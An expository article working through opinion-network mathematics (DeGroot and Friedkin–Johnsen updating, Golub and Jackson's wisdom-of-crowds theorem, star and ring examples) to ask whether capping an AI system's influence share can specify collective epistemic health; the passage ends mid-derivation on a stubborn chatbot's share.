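# Capping one source's share of influence as a test of collective epistemic health

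## Opinion networks and what a share of influence means

An influence share measures how much one person's or source's starting opinion counts toward a group's final opinion. The shares in a group add up to 1, so the starting opinion of a source with a share of 0.2 has a fifth of the weight in the final opinion. The same arithmetic applies to a committee of three and to a population that gets its news from a handful of outlets. Social psychologists, statisticians and economists have worked with such numbers since the 1950s.

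An AI system can also have a share of influence. If many people ask one system about a medical treatment or next year's inflation and then discuss it with each other, the system's answer affects the group's final view both directly and second-hand. An upper limit on that system's influence share (a cap, written c) might serve as a test of whether the group still forms its beliefs well. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) supports this idea with a theorem that a growing group of people who keep averaging one another's opinions reaches the truth if and only if the largest influence share shrinks towards zero.

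### Why averaging works, and when it fails

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox, from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. According to Karl Pearson's chapter *Statistical Investigations*, Galton thought the sixpenny entrance fee had kept jokers away and most of the guessers were butchers and farmers who knew the trade. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, re-examined the data, corrected some errors and found that the mean guess matched the true weight exactly.

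The usual explanation is statistical. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, each with an error that averages zero over many trials and has variance σ² (the average squared error). The errors are independent, so knowing one person's error doesn't help predict anyone else's. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the n errors has variance nσ². The mean divides that sum by n, so its variance is nσ²/n² = σ²/n. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so the mean of a hundred estimates has a tenth of one person's typical error.

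Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs from person to person, so if everyone guesses a tenth too low, the mean is also a tenth too low, however large the crowd. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites three experiments in which the crowd's mean missed the number of candies in a jar by 16.5%, the length of a paper strip by 1.8% and the number of pages in a book by 28.4%. The best individual guess came within 2% each time. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, compared real crowds with artificial crowds of unbiased forecasters. The artificial crowds beat most of their members in practically every forecast, while the real ones had only a moderate advantage, so Galton's ox probably makes crowds look more accurate than they usually are.

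A loss of independence is harder to notice. When people see each other's predictions before making their own, the predictions become correlated and the crowd can do worse, according to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014). Majority votes have the same weakness because they depend on individual accuracy above chance and errors that are not highly correlated, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). People who never meet can also make the same mistake if they take it from the same source, so a thousand people who repeat one AI system's wrong answer add only one independent error.

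If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the mean of n opinions is as accurate as the mean of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Two recent papers report this correlation for panels of language models that act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

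Adding judges would not help much. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than five independent judges at the first correlation and fewer than three at the second (derived here).

### DeGroot updating

The averages above count everyone once, but people who talk to each other hear some opinions and miss others, trust some people more than others, and hear the same view from several people. An influence network describes this with a table of weights. Each row lists how much one person relies on each member of the group, including themselves, when revising an opinion. The entries in a row add up to 1. The entry wᵢⱼ is the direct weight that person i gives to source j.

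In DeGroot updating, everyone replaces their opinion in each round with the weighted average of the opinions they have just heard:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) recount in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* that the social psychologist John French proposed a special case of the rule in 1956, in which each person moves to the unweighted mean of the opinions they can see. French wanted to measure social power, which is another name for the influence share. The statistician Morris DeGroot arrived at the general rule in 1974 while studying how a panel of experts with different probability estimates might agree on a common one. DeGroot allowed any weights and did not require any expert to know what the whole panel thinks.

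In a network of three people, Ann and Carl each listen to themselves and to Bob, and Bob listens to all three. Ann, Bob and Carl start with opinions of 10, 20 and 60, respectively.

| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Bob | Weight on Carl | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 21.25 | 24.375 | 27.5 |
| Bob | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
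| Carl | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 33.75 | 30.625 | 27.5 |

In the first round Ann moves to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, Bob to 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 27.5, and Carl to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40. The gap between Ann and Carl halves every round, and all three converge on 27.5. Ann and Carl each have an influence share of 0.25 and Bob has 0.5, which gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 27.5 (derived here). The result is below 30, the plain average of the starting opinions, because Bob's 20 has twice the weight of Carl's 60.

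### Why the shares form an eigenvector

Nobody has to run the rounds to find the shares. If an observer starts the clock one round late, the group still ends up in the same place. So the shares, applied to the opinions after round one, must give the same total as they gave at the start, and they do: 0.25 × 15 + 0.5 × 27.5 + 0.25 × 40 = 27.5. For this to hold whatever the starting opinions were, every share has to satisfy

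sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ wᵢⱼ

A person's share is the sum of the shares of everyone who relies on them, each multiplied by the direct weight the relying person gives them. For the whole table W, this condition is s = sW, where s is the row of shares. Multiplying s by W leaves it unchanged, so s is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. In the example, Ann's share is half of her own share plus a quarter of Bob's, so it equals half of Bob's. The same is true of Carl's. Since the three shares add up to 1, Bob has 0.5 and the others have 0.25 each.

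Google's PageRank, which scores web pages by the links pointing to them, uses nearly the same equation. As Golub and Jackson explain, a page with ten links gives a tenth of its weight to each page it links to, and a page scores highly when high-scoring pages link to it. Both scores can also be pictured as a long random walk. In an opinion network, the walk starts with anyone and repeatedly moves to a person chosen with probability equal to the direct weight the current person gives them. The fraction of time the walk spends at each person is that person's share. Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, notes that nothing outside the network anchors these scores. A high share therefore reflects reliance by people on whom others rely, and is no evidence that the source is right.

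The equation applies only if the group's opinions eventually settle. Two people who each fully adopt the other's opinion at every step will swap views forever. Golub and Jackson's conditions rule this out. A chain of reliance must lead from every person to every other, and the lengths of the loops in the network must have no common factor above 1. The second condition holds if anyone gives some weight to their own opinion.

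Averaging opinions is defensible in the first round. If errors follow a bell curve and people weight each source by the precision of its information, the weighted average is the Bayesian estimate. The later rounds are harder to defend, because people keep using the same weights as if each round brought new evidence, when much of what they hear is old opinion repeated back to them. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, presents the rule as a rough approximation of careful learning, or perhaps a better description of people who are less careful. A later extension, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, lets each person also keep part of their starting opinion, so the group may not end in agreement. A person's share of influence can still be defined in that model. Jia, Mirtabatabaei and colleagues, in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, define social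 power as the average effect of a person's opinion on everyone else's final opinion.

### Direct weight is a poor guide to influence share

Ann gives Carl no direct weight, but a quarter of her final opinion comes from him through Bob. Asking Ann in a survey whom she listens to would not reveal this.

Averaging the direct weights over the whole group does not reliably fix the problem. In the example above, the average direct weights happen to equal the shares. In Wolitzky's three-person example they differ slightly, at 0.278, 0.361 and 0.361 against shares of 0.273, 0.364 and 0.364. The gap can be much wider. Suppose nine readers each split their weight evenly between their own opinion and an editor's. The editor splits evenly between their own opinion and that of an AI system, and the system's output draws evenly on its own earlier position and the editor's. No one else relies on the readers,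 so their shares are zero. The editor and the system give each other equal weight, so each has a share of 0.5. Averaged over the ten people, the direct weight on the system is only 0.05 (derived here). A cap of 0.1 on average direct weight would allow this arrangement, although half of what everybody finally believes comes from the system. Golub makes the general point that a single link from a highly influential person can be enough to make a source influential.

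A person can also raise their share by listening less to others. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe French's version of the same three-person line, in which the middle person gives a third of their weight to each member of the group, including themselves. The shares are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Bob, who gives himself half of his weight, has a larger share than French's middle person, 1/2 instead of 3/7. If Bob gives himself weight w and splits the rest evenly between the other two, his share is 1/(3 − 2w), which approaches 1 as he stops listening to them (derived here).

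### Two senses of epistemic health

The first part of epistemic health is accuracy, meaning how close the group's final opinion is to the truth on average. If Ann, Bob and Carl start with independent errors of equal variance σ², their final opinion has variance (0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25²)σ² = 0.375σ², compared with 0.333σ² for a plain average of their initial opinions. Bob's extra influence makes the group slightly less accurate because the other two errors offset less of his.

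The second sense is resistance to one source's error. If Bob's starting opinion changes by 12, the group's final opinion changes by 6, while the same change in Ann's starting opinion changes it by 3. In DeGroot updating, a source's share of influence is the ratio of the group's change to the source's change, so a cap of c guarantees that an error of size d in one source shifts the group's final opinion by at most c × d. For groups that do not average in this simple way, Golub asks how far the outcome can depend on any small set of starting opinions and describes much of this question as open.

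A group that defers almost entirely to one excellent forecaster may be very accurate but have hardly any protection when the forecaster is wrong. Resistance to one source's errors depends only on the shares, while accuracy also depends on how good the sources are. The guarantee also covers only one source at a time. If three AI systems with shares of 0.1 each make the same mistake, the group moves by 0.3 of it, and the panels of AI judges give some reason to expect that different systems will often be wrong together.

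### What a specification is

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough that someone can test whether a system meets it or prove that it does. "The assistant should not have too much sway over public opinion" does not qualify, since two honest inspectors could look at the same facts and disagree. "In this group, on this question, no source's influence share exceeds 0.4" comes much closer, because anyone with the table of weights can solve for the shares and compare the largest with the cap. Bob's share is 0.5, so this group fails the test.

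Obtaining the table of weights is harder than calculating shares from it. Suppose an inspector knows only that Bob's weight on himself is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that he splits the rest evenly. The formula above then gives him a share between 0.45 and 0.56. The group still fails a cap of 0.4 and would pass a cap of 0.6, but the inspector can't tell whether it passes a cap of 0.5 (derived here). A usable specification therefore has to state how precisely the inspector must measure the weights, and whether a group passes or fails when the measurements don't settle the question.

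A test covers only the networks that somebody has measured, while a proof covers every network that satisfies its assumptions, such as fixed weights and DeGroot updating. The proof applies to real people only to the extent that those assumptions describe them. AI systems add a further difficulty because their users set the weights. The same software could meet the cap one month and break it the next because more people had started to rely on it.

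## Why large crowds find the truth only if every share shrinks

Golub and Jackson give a reason to cap influence shares. Their theorem concerns crowds that keep growing. In a small group, even an equally weighted average keeps some error, because there are too few independent errors to offset one another fully. In a very large group, they do offset one another, so any error that remains must come from how people listen to each other.

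### The assumptions and the theorem

The truth is a number μ between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of patients whom a drug helps. Each person starts with a signal, their own first estimate of μ, which also lies between 0 and 1. The signals are independent and unbiased, so each one would average μ over many trials. Some people can be better informed than others, but every signal has a variance of at least a fixed σ² > 0. Without this minimum, a growing crowd might reach the truth only because newcomers with almost perfect information kept joining. People then follow DeGroot updating with fixed weights and receive no new evidence.

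A society in this model is a sequence of networks, one for each population size n. Golub and Jackson first let opinions settle in each network, then compare the settled opinions across population sizes. They call the sequence wise if, for any margin of error, however small, the probability that anybody's settled opinion misses the truth by more than that margin approaches zero as n grows.

Let s₁(n) be the largest influence share in the network of n people. The theorem is that the sequence is wise if and only if s₁(n) approaches zero as n grows. This holds for any distribution of the signals that meets the assumptions.

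The theorem also covers populations in which some groups listen only to themselves. Each such group settles on its own opinion, and its members' shares add up to 1 within the group. In a group of ten, at least one member must therefore have a share of a tenth or more, which makes the whole society unwise however large the rest of it becomes (derived here).

### The proof

The final opinion X is the sum of the starting opinions, each multiplied by its holder's share. Its mean is μ, since the signals are unbiased and the shares add up to 1. Multiplying an error by s multiplies its variance by s², and variances of independent errors add. If v is the largest variance of any individual signal, then

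Var(X) ≤ v Σᵢ sᵢ² ≤ v s₁ Σᵢ sᵢ = v s₁

The middle step works because no share exceeds s₁, so sᵢ² is at most s₁sᵢ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity lands more than ε from its mean is at most its variance divided by ε², which here is at most v s₁/ε². For any fixed ε, this probability approaches zero as s₁ does. For example, if individual signals have a typical error of 0.2 (so v = 0.04) and no share exceeds 0.001, the crowd misses the truth by more than 0.05 at most 1.6% of the time (derived here).

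Conversely, suppose that someone's share stays above some fixed s, however large the crowd becomes. That person's error alone contributes at least s²σ² to the variance of the final opinion. Opinions here lie between 0 and 1, so no miss can exceed 1, and a few enormous errors can't account for this variance. Misses of up to ε add at most ε² to the average squared error, and larger ones add at most their probability. So s²σ² is at most ε² plus the probability of missing by more than ε. Setting ε = sσ/2 shows that this probability is at least ¾s²σ² (derived here). The bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on the size of the crowd, so the sequence can't be wise.

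### A ring and a star

Suppose people sit in a ring, and each gives a third of their weight to themselves and a third to each neighbour. Everyone's position is the same, so each of the n people has a 1/n share of the influence. The ring is wise, even though each person hears only two others directly.

In a star, everyone listens to themselves and to one person at the centre, the hub, who listens to everybody. With equal weights, each person on the outside gives half of their weight to the hub, and the hub gives 1/n to each person, including themselves. Let h be the hub's share and u the share of each of the others. The share equation for someone on the outside is u = u/2 + h/n, so u = 2h/n. All the shares add up to 1, which gives h + (n − 1) × 2h/n = 1, and therefore

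h = n/(3n − 2)

For three people, the center's share is 3/7, the same as the middle person's share in French's version of the three-person line. As n grows, the center's share falls toward a third rather than to zero, so the star is not wise.

The effective number of sources measures the resulting loss of accuracy. When all signals have variance v, the final opinion has variance v Σ sᵢ², while the plain average of m independent signals has variance v/m. The two are equal when m = 1/Σ sᵢ², which is the effective number of sources (derived here, as are the figures in the table).

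| People | Largest share, ring | Effective number, ring | Largest share, star | Effective number, star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.357 | 5.76 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.336 | 8.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.334 | 8.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.333 | 9.00 |

In a star network, where everyone is connected only to one central person, the collective estimate of a million people is about as accurate as the average of nine independent estimates. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the central person's own estimate.

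Both networks follow a degree rule, which Golub and Jackson credit to the economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel. A person's degree is their number of links, counting a link to themselves if they use their own opinion. If every link runs both ways and people weight everyone they are linked to equally, a person's share is their degree divided by D, the sum of everyone's degrees. To check this, suppose each person with d links has a share of d/D. They give 1/d of their weight to each link, so 1/D of influence passes along every link, and a person with k links receives k/D, which is the share we started with. Such a network is wise if and only if the highest degree becomes a vanishing fraction of D as the network grows.

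Small changes in whom people listen to can greatly change the hub's share. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (Bullo, Fagnani and Franci, 2019) uses a star in which only the hub gives any weight to their own opinion, and the hub's share tends to a half instead of a third.

Bullo and colleagues also looked at networks that grow as newcomers link to people who already have many links. If a person's chance of gaining a link is proportional to the number they already have, the highest degree grows roughly as the square root of n, while the total of all degrees grows in proportion to n, so the largest share still shrinks to zero. If the chance rises more than proportionally, one person ends up linked to a fixed fraction of the population and the crowd is no longer wise. *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2023) shows that even when the links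 stay the same, a wise society can become unwise if people give enough extra weight to their better-connected neighbours.

### Prominent families

Large shares are harder to spot when links run one way or weights are unequal. Suppose every reader in a country gives 4% of their weight to each of five editors and the rest to themselves and their friends. None of these links looks extreme. But if S is the editors' joint share, the readers hold the remaining 1 − S and pass a fifth of it to the editors, so S is at least 0.2(1 − S). Together, the editors therefore hold at least a sixth of all influence, and one of them holds at least a thirtieth, however many readers there are. If the editors give only 5% of their weight to readers, their joint share rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8 (derived here).

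Golub and Jackson call such a group a prominent family. A family is a choice of one group from each network in the sequence. It is uniformly prominent if, for some fixed α above zero, everyone outside the group in every network gives it a total weight of at least α after some number of rounds. The number of rounds can differ between networks, so outsiders may rely on the family only indirectly. By the same reasoning as for the editors, the family's joint share is at least α/(1 + α). If the family never has more than q members, some member in every network has a share of at least α/(q(1 + α)), so the society is not wise.

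The converse is also true. In Golub's restatement, a sequence is wise if and only if it has no prominent family of bounded size. If one person's share stays above some level, after enough rounds everybody relies on that person to about that extent, so the person is a prominent family of one. This condition is hard to use as a test because an inspector may have to follow the weights through any number of rounds. Golub considers it useful mainly for ruling wisdom out quickly, and adds that no one yet knows conditions that are both exact and easy to interpret.

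The restriction to bounded size matters because the theorem allows influential families that grow with the population. In a population of a million, a family of a thousand could hold half of all influence with a share of only 0.0005 each, and their errors would largely cancel if they were independent. The theorem would not apply if all thousand took their starting opinions from one AI system.

### The royal family

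An earlier form of the idea is the "royal family" in *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal 1996), a working paper that became a journal article in 1998. In its model, people learn from the results of actions, as farmers do when they try a new crop. For example, an endless line of farmers might choose each season between an old crop, which succeeds half the time, and a new one with an unknown success rate. Each farmer sees their own results, those of the farmers on either side, and those of five people whom everybody watches. The new crop is in fact better and succeeds with probability π > 1/2. All the farmers start out moderately optimistic about the new crop and plant it.

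All five members of the royal family fail in the first season with probability (1 − π)⁵. Every farmer has then seen five failures and at most three local successes. The two extra failures are enough to overturn moderate optimism, so everyone goes back to the old crop and never learns that the new one was better. If π is 0.6, this happens about 1% of the time (derived here), even though infinitely many farmers tried the new crop. Bala and Goyal show that without the royal family the farmers always settle on the better crop eventually, so the extra information links make them worse off.

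Under this mechanism, a farmer who is stubbornly confident in the new crop helps everybody, because their fields keep producing evidence. Under DeGroot updating, which Golub and Jackson's model uses, no new evidence arrives after the start, and someone who sticks to their opinion just gains influence.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) show by example that a royal family can prevent learning even among people who update by the rules of probability and act strategically. Choi, Goyal and colleagues found in the laboratory that royal-family networks were more likely than two other kinds to sustain an incorrect consensus (*Learning in Networks*).

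### Balance and minimal out-dispersion

Golub and Jackson also looked for conditions on the direct weights that could be checked without tracing influence through many rounds. They found two that together guarantee wisdom.

Balance requires that the ratio of the weight a small group receives from outsiders to the weight it gives them stay below some fixed limit as the population grows. This must hold for every group up to a certain size, and that size must also grow without limit, though it may grow very slowly. An unbroken stretch of the ring receives two-thirds of a unit of weight from outside and gives back the same, so its ratio is 1. The hub of the star receives a half from each of the n − 1 others and gives each of them 1/n, so its ratio is n/2 and balance fails (derived here).

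Influence has to be measured as a ratio because the amount of attention a source receives can mislead. In an example from Golub and Jackson, each follower gives a leader weight a and keeps the rest, while the leader gives the followers a total weight of b. The leader's share of influence is a/(a + b). If a and b are both 1%, the leader has half of all influence even though the followers hardly listen, because the leader listens to them just as little.

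Balance alone is not enough. In another of their examples, people stand in a line, and each gives a large part of their weight to the person in front and the rest to the person behind. Suppose the split is two-thirds to one-third, and the people at the two ends keep the weight they would have given to a missing neighbour. Each person then has half the influence of the person in front, so in a long line the shares are close to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Only one other person listens to the leader at the front, and nobody receives a total weight of more than 4/3, but the leader's starting opinion makes up about half of everyone's final opinion. The effective number of sources is 3, even with a million people (derived here).

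Minimal out-dispersion rules out this arrangement. It requires that there be a group size q and a weight r above zero such that any group of at least q people that stays finite as the population grows gives a total weight of at least r to any set containing nearly the whole population. The people at the front of the line violate this condition because they listen only to each other and to one person behind them.

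Together, the conditions prevent a small group from staying influential. Balance limits how much influence the group can draw from the many people outside it, each of whom has very little. Minimal out-dispersion makes the group give some of its weight to outsiders, so it can't sustain its influence by itself. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The ring is wise but fails minimal out-dispersion, because any fixed group in it listens only to itself and a few neighbours (derived here). A network that fails one of the conditions may therefore be healthy, so they are a poor basis for a rule that penalises failure.

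### How fast people agree

Golub and Jackson show with four simple networks that the speed of a consensus is unrelated to its accuracy, so how quickly people agree doesn't indicate how well they share information.

| Whom people listen to | Speed of agreement | Wise? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | Immediate | Yes |
| One person only | Immediate | No |
| Mostly themselves, and everyone else equally | Slow | Yes |
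| Mostly themselves, and otherwise one person | Slow | No |

How quickly a network reaches agreement depends mainly on how divided it is. Groups take a long time to agree with each other when their members give most of their weight to people inside their own group, or when only a few links connect the groups. Cheng and colleagues qualify this for networks where people weight their neighbours by popularity. Favouring popular people in these networks can speed up agreement while making it less accurate, but it sometimes slows agreement instead.

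The theorem also assumes that people talk until they agree, which in a large network can take longer than any real discussion. Bullo and colleagues found that a network can be wise after a few rounds but not in the long run, and vice versa. In the line described above, with a million people, no one's starting opinion makes up more than about 0.1% of the average opinion after ten rounds (derived here from their bound), although the leader's eventually makes up half. The opposite happens when a star is joined to a crowd in which everyone listens to everyone. The hub's starting opinion makes up about half of the average after one round but almost none of it in the long run. This network would meet a cap on long-run shares even if the discussion stopped after one round.

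Bullo and colleagues prove that in two-way networks with equal weights, no one's weight in the average opinion exceeds twice the square root of the largest average direct weight, after any number of rounds. If nobody receives an average direct weight above 0.0001, no final share can exceed 0.02 (derived here). An inspector could therefore bound the shares from a survey of direct weights. This limit does not cover one-way links, and the line shows how badly it can fail when weights are unequal.

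### A bound for one real network

The theorem doesn't give a maximum share for any one source. A town whose local newspaper has a share of 0.3 is a single network, and it could belong to a wise sequence or an unwise one depending on what happens to that share as the town grows. Setting a cap therefore requires a result about a group of fixed size.

The first half of the proof also limits the error of a finite group. If every share is at most c and every signal has a variance of at most v, then Σ sᵢ² is at most c, and the final opinion has a variance of at most cv. The effective number of sources is therefore at least 1/c (derived here). Under a cap of 0.1, the group is at least as accurate as ten independent people, and its typical error is at most 32% of an individual's. Guaranteeing a tenth of an individual's typical error through the cap alone requires a cap of 0.01. A group of n people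 cannot meet a cap below 1/n, because the shares add up to 1.

The guarantee is cautious. Bullo and colleagues use the fact that the sum of squared shares lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself. So when the largest share is a third, the effective number is between 3 and 9. Three people with a third each give 3, and a very large star gives nearly 9. An inspector who knows all the shares should calculate the effective number directly, because the largest share only narrows it to this range.

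A cap also limits the damage from a source that is consistently wrong, since an error of b in one source moves the final opinion by at most cb. Adding the random errors gives an average squared error of at most c²b² + cv. Suppose individuals have a typical error of 10 and one source is always 20 too high. With a cap of 0.1, the average squared error is at most 4 + 10 = 14, or a typical error of about 3.7. With a cap of 0.5, the bound is 100 + 50 = 150, or a typical error of about 12, so the cap no longer guarantees that the group does better than one unbiased individual (derived here). The calculation assumes that only one source is biased, and no cap removes an error that everybody shares.

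When all signals are equally good, a cap can't conflict with the crowd's accuracy. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) prove in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* that no set of shares beats equal ones in this case. If some people are better informed, the best shares are proportional to the accuracy of each person's signal (one divided by its variance), and a strict cap may give a well-informed source too little influence.

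### Why capping only the AI system is not enough

The bound on variance holds only if every share is at most c. If a regulator capped only an AI system's share, at 0.05, one television presenter could hold the other 0.95, and the effective number of sources would be about 1.1 (derived here). The AI system would meet its cap, but the population would believe whatever the presenter believed at the start.

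Less extreme cases are more likely to matter, because influence taken from an AI system must pass to other sources. In the table below, an AI system and a presenter start with shares of 0.3 and 0.2, and a very large number of people hold the remaining 0.5 in tiny shares. All sources have independent errors with the same variance (derived here).

| Arrangement | AI system's share | Presenter's share | Effective number of sources |
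|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.7 |
| AI system capped at 0.1, presenter gains the rest | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| AI system capped at 0.1, everyone else gains a little | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Both capped at 0.1, everyone else gains a little | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 |

The cap makes the crowd less accurate if the AI system's former users turn to the presenter, but it more than doubles the effective number of sources if they turn to each other.

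Capping the AI system alone still provides one of the cap's two benefits. In every capped row, an error of 10 in the system's starting opinion moves the final opinion by 1 instead of 3, no matter who gains the influence it loses. That may be enough for a regulator who worries only about a faulty or manipulated system. A regulator who also wants the crowd to be accurate has to measure the other large shares too, including those of people and organisations unconnected to AI.

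## Measuring the share of a source that does not listen

An inspector has to calculate an AI system's share before capping it, but the share equation gives a useless result for most of today's systems. The equation suits people like Bob, who revise their opinions as they hear others. A deployed chatbot's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, stay fixed until its developer trains it again. The chatbot may change its answer when a user argues with it, but the next user's conversation starts from the same parameters. For the population as a whole, the chatbot is a stubborn source, meaning one that others listen to but never revises its own opinion.

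### Why the share rises to 1

A stubborn source gives itself a direct weight of 1. Its share must therefore equal itself plus the sum of everyone else's shares, each multiplied by the direct weight that person gives the source. That sum must be zero, so anyone else who gives the source any weight has a share of zero. By the same equation, anyone who relies on those people also has a share of zero, and so on along every chain of reliance that leads to the source. If the source reaches everyone, its own share is 1 (derived here). Proskurnikov and Tempo give the matching result for opinions, that when a network's only stubborn source reaches everybody, the whole group ends up with that source's opinion.

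The size of the direct weight affects only how long the takeover takes. Suppose everyone gives the source a direct weight of β in each round and divides the rest among people. The share of their opinions that comes from people's starting views is multiplied by 1 − β each round, so after t rounds the source accounts for 1 − (1 − β)ᵗ of their opinions (derived here).

| Direct weight on the source | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 200 rounds | Long run |
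|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 18% | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Every AI system of this kind would therefore exceed a cap on the long-run DeGroot share, however rarely people consult it, and so would a printed encyclopaedia.

A second stubborn source splits the influence with the first, and everyone else still has none. In an example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, a person gives a third of their weight to each of two stubborn neighbours and a third to themselves, and their opinion ends up exactly halfway between the neighbours' opinions. More generally, if everyone gives a chatbot a direct weight of β and a stubborn columnist a direct weight of γ, the chatbot's share is β/(β + γ). With β at 0.02, that is 50% if the columnist also gets 0.02, and 95% if the columnist gets 0.001. Because the stubborn sources hold all the influence, meeting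 a cap of 0.1 would take at least ten of them (derived here).

The problem with DeGroot updating is that nobody in the model holds on to their own evidence. After enough rounds, even a doctor who has prescribed a drug for twenty years would believe whatever the chatbot's answer implies about it.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that a very wide class of mathematical models predicted that groups would end in complete agreement, which real communities rarely do. He asked what one would have to assume to get lasting disagreement. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed that people never entirely let go of their initial opinions. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, experiments with small and medium-sized groups support the Friedkin-Johnsen model, while most models of opinion lack such support.

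Each person i has a susceptibility aᵢ between 0 and 1. In every round, a fraction aᵢ of their revised opinion comes from the usual weighted average, and the remaining 1 − aᵢ comes from their own starting opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − aᵢ) xᵢ(0)

If everyone's susceptibility is 1, this is DeGroot updating. A stubborn source has a susceptibility of 0.

To find where opinions settle, write A for the table with the susceptibilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I for the same table with every susceptibility set to 1. Settled opinions no longer change, so they satisfy x = AWx + (I − A)x(0). Solving for x gives x = Vx(0), where

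V = (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A)

The entry of V in row j and column i is the weight of i's starting opinion in j's final opinion. Each row adds up to 1. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl keep their direct weights from before but now each have a susceptibility of 0.5 (derived here).

| | Weight on Ann's start | Weight on Bob's start | Weight on Carl's start | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.708 | 0.250 | 0.042 | 14.6 |
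| Bob | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 23.8 |
| Carl | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.708 | 47.9 |
| Column average | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.292 | 28.8 |

Ann, Bob and Carl no longer agree, so a person's share is now the average of their column of V, which is Friedkin's definition of social power. The three shares add up to 1, and Bob's has fallen from 0.5 to 0.417 because Ann and Carl now hold on to some of their own views.

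The random walk that pictures DeGroot shares also works for V, except that it can now stop. It starts at the person whose final opinion we want to explain. At each person i it stops with probability 1 − aᵢ, and otherwise it moves on as before. The probability that a walk from Ann stops at Bob is Bob's weight in Ann's final opinion. In DeGroot updating, the walk never stops at a person who listens to others, so it continues until it reaches a stubborn source, if there is one, and that source gets all the weight. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, most walks may stop before they reach the source.

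The formula for V works if and only if every eigenvalue of AW is smaller than 1 in absolute value, written ρ(AW) < 1. *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (Tian, Fontan and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition in this form. It requires every walk to stop eventually, so each person must either keep some weight on their own starting opinion or rely, through some chain, on somebody who does. A closed circle of friends who are all fully susceptible would break the condition, because they would follow DeGroot updating among themselves.

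When everyone has the same susceptibility a, the shares in a group of n satisfy

sⱼ = (1 − a)/n + a Σᵢ sᵢ wᵢⱼ

This is the equation for PageRank. Google's original version set a to 0.85, so an imaginary reader followed links 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page. At a = 0, everybody has a share of 1/n. As a approaches 1, the shares approach those of French's model if the group would reach agreement under DeGroot updating. Bob receives half of everybody's weight, so his share is (1 − a)/3 + a/2, which rises from a third towards a half as a increases (derived here).

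If susceptibilities differ, people who hold on to their opinions gain influence. Shrinate and Tripathy (2024), in *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model*, note that when everyone is at least partly stubborn or has a chain of reliance to somebody who is, only the stubborn have any influence, so a person who gives up their starting opinion completely has a share of zero. Tian and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper on crowds that if network position gives nobody an advantage, discussion makes the group more accurate when its better-informed members are less susceptible, and less accurate when they are more susceptible. A chatbot has the lowest possible susceptibility, whether or not it is well informed.

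An inspector needs more information to measure influence under this model than under DeGroot updating. Tian, Fontan and colleagues point out that calculating even one person's share requires the whole table of weights and everyone's susceptibility. They designed a way for people to estimate their own shares by exchanging running estimates with those who listen to them, and proved that the estimates converge to the true values. A chatbot's operator could use this method only if the chatbot's users kept reporting estimates of their own influence.

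### The share of a chatbot among similar people

A simple case shows what matters most. Suppose everyone has the same susceptibility a and gives a stubborn source the same direct weight β, with the remaining 1 − β going to other people. Let S be the source's weight in each person's final opinion. A fraction a of that opinion comes from others. Of this fraction, β comes straight from the source and 1 − β comes from people whose own opinions contain S of it. So

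S = a(β + (1 − β)S)

and therefore

S = aβ / (1 − a(1 − β))

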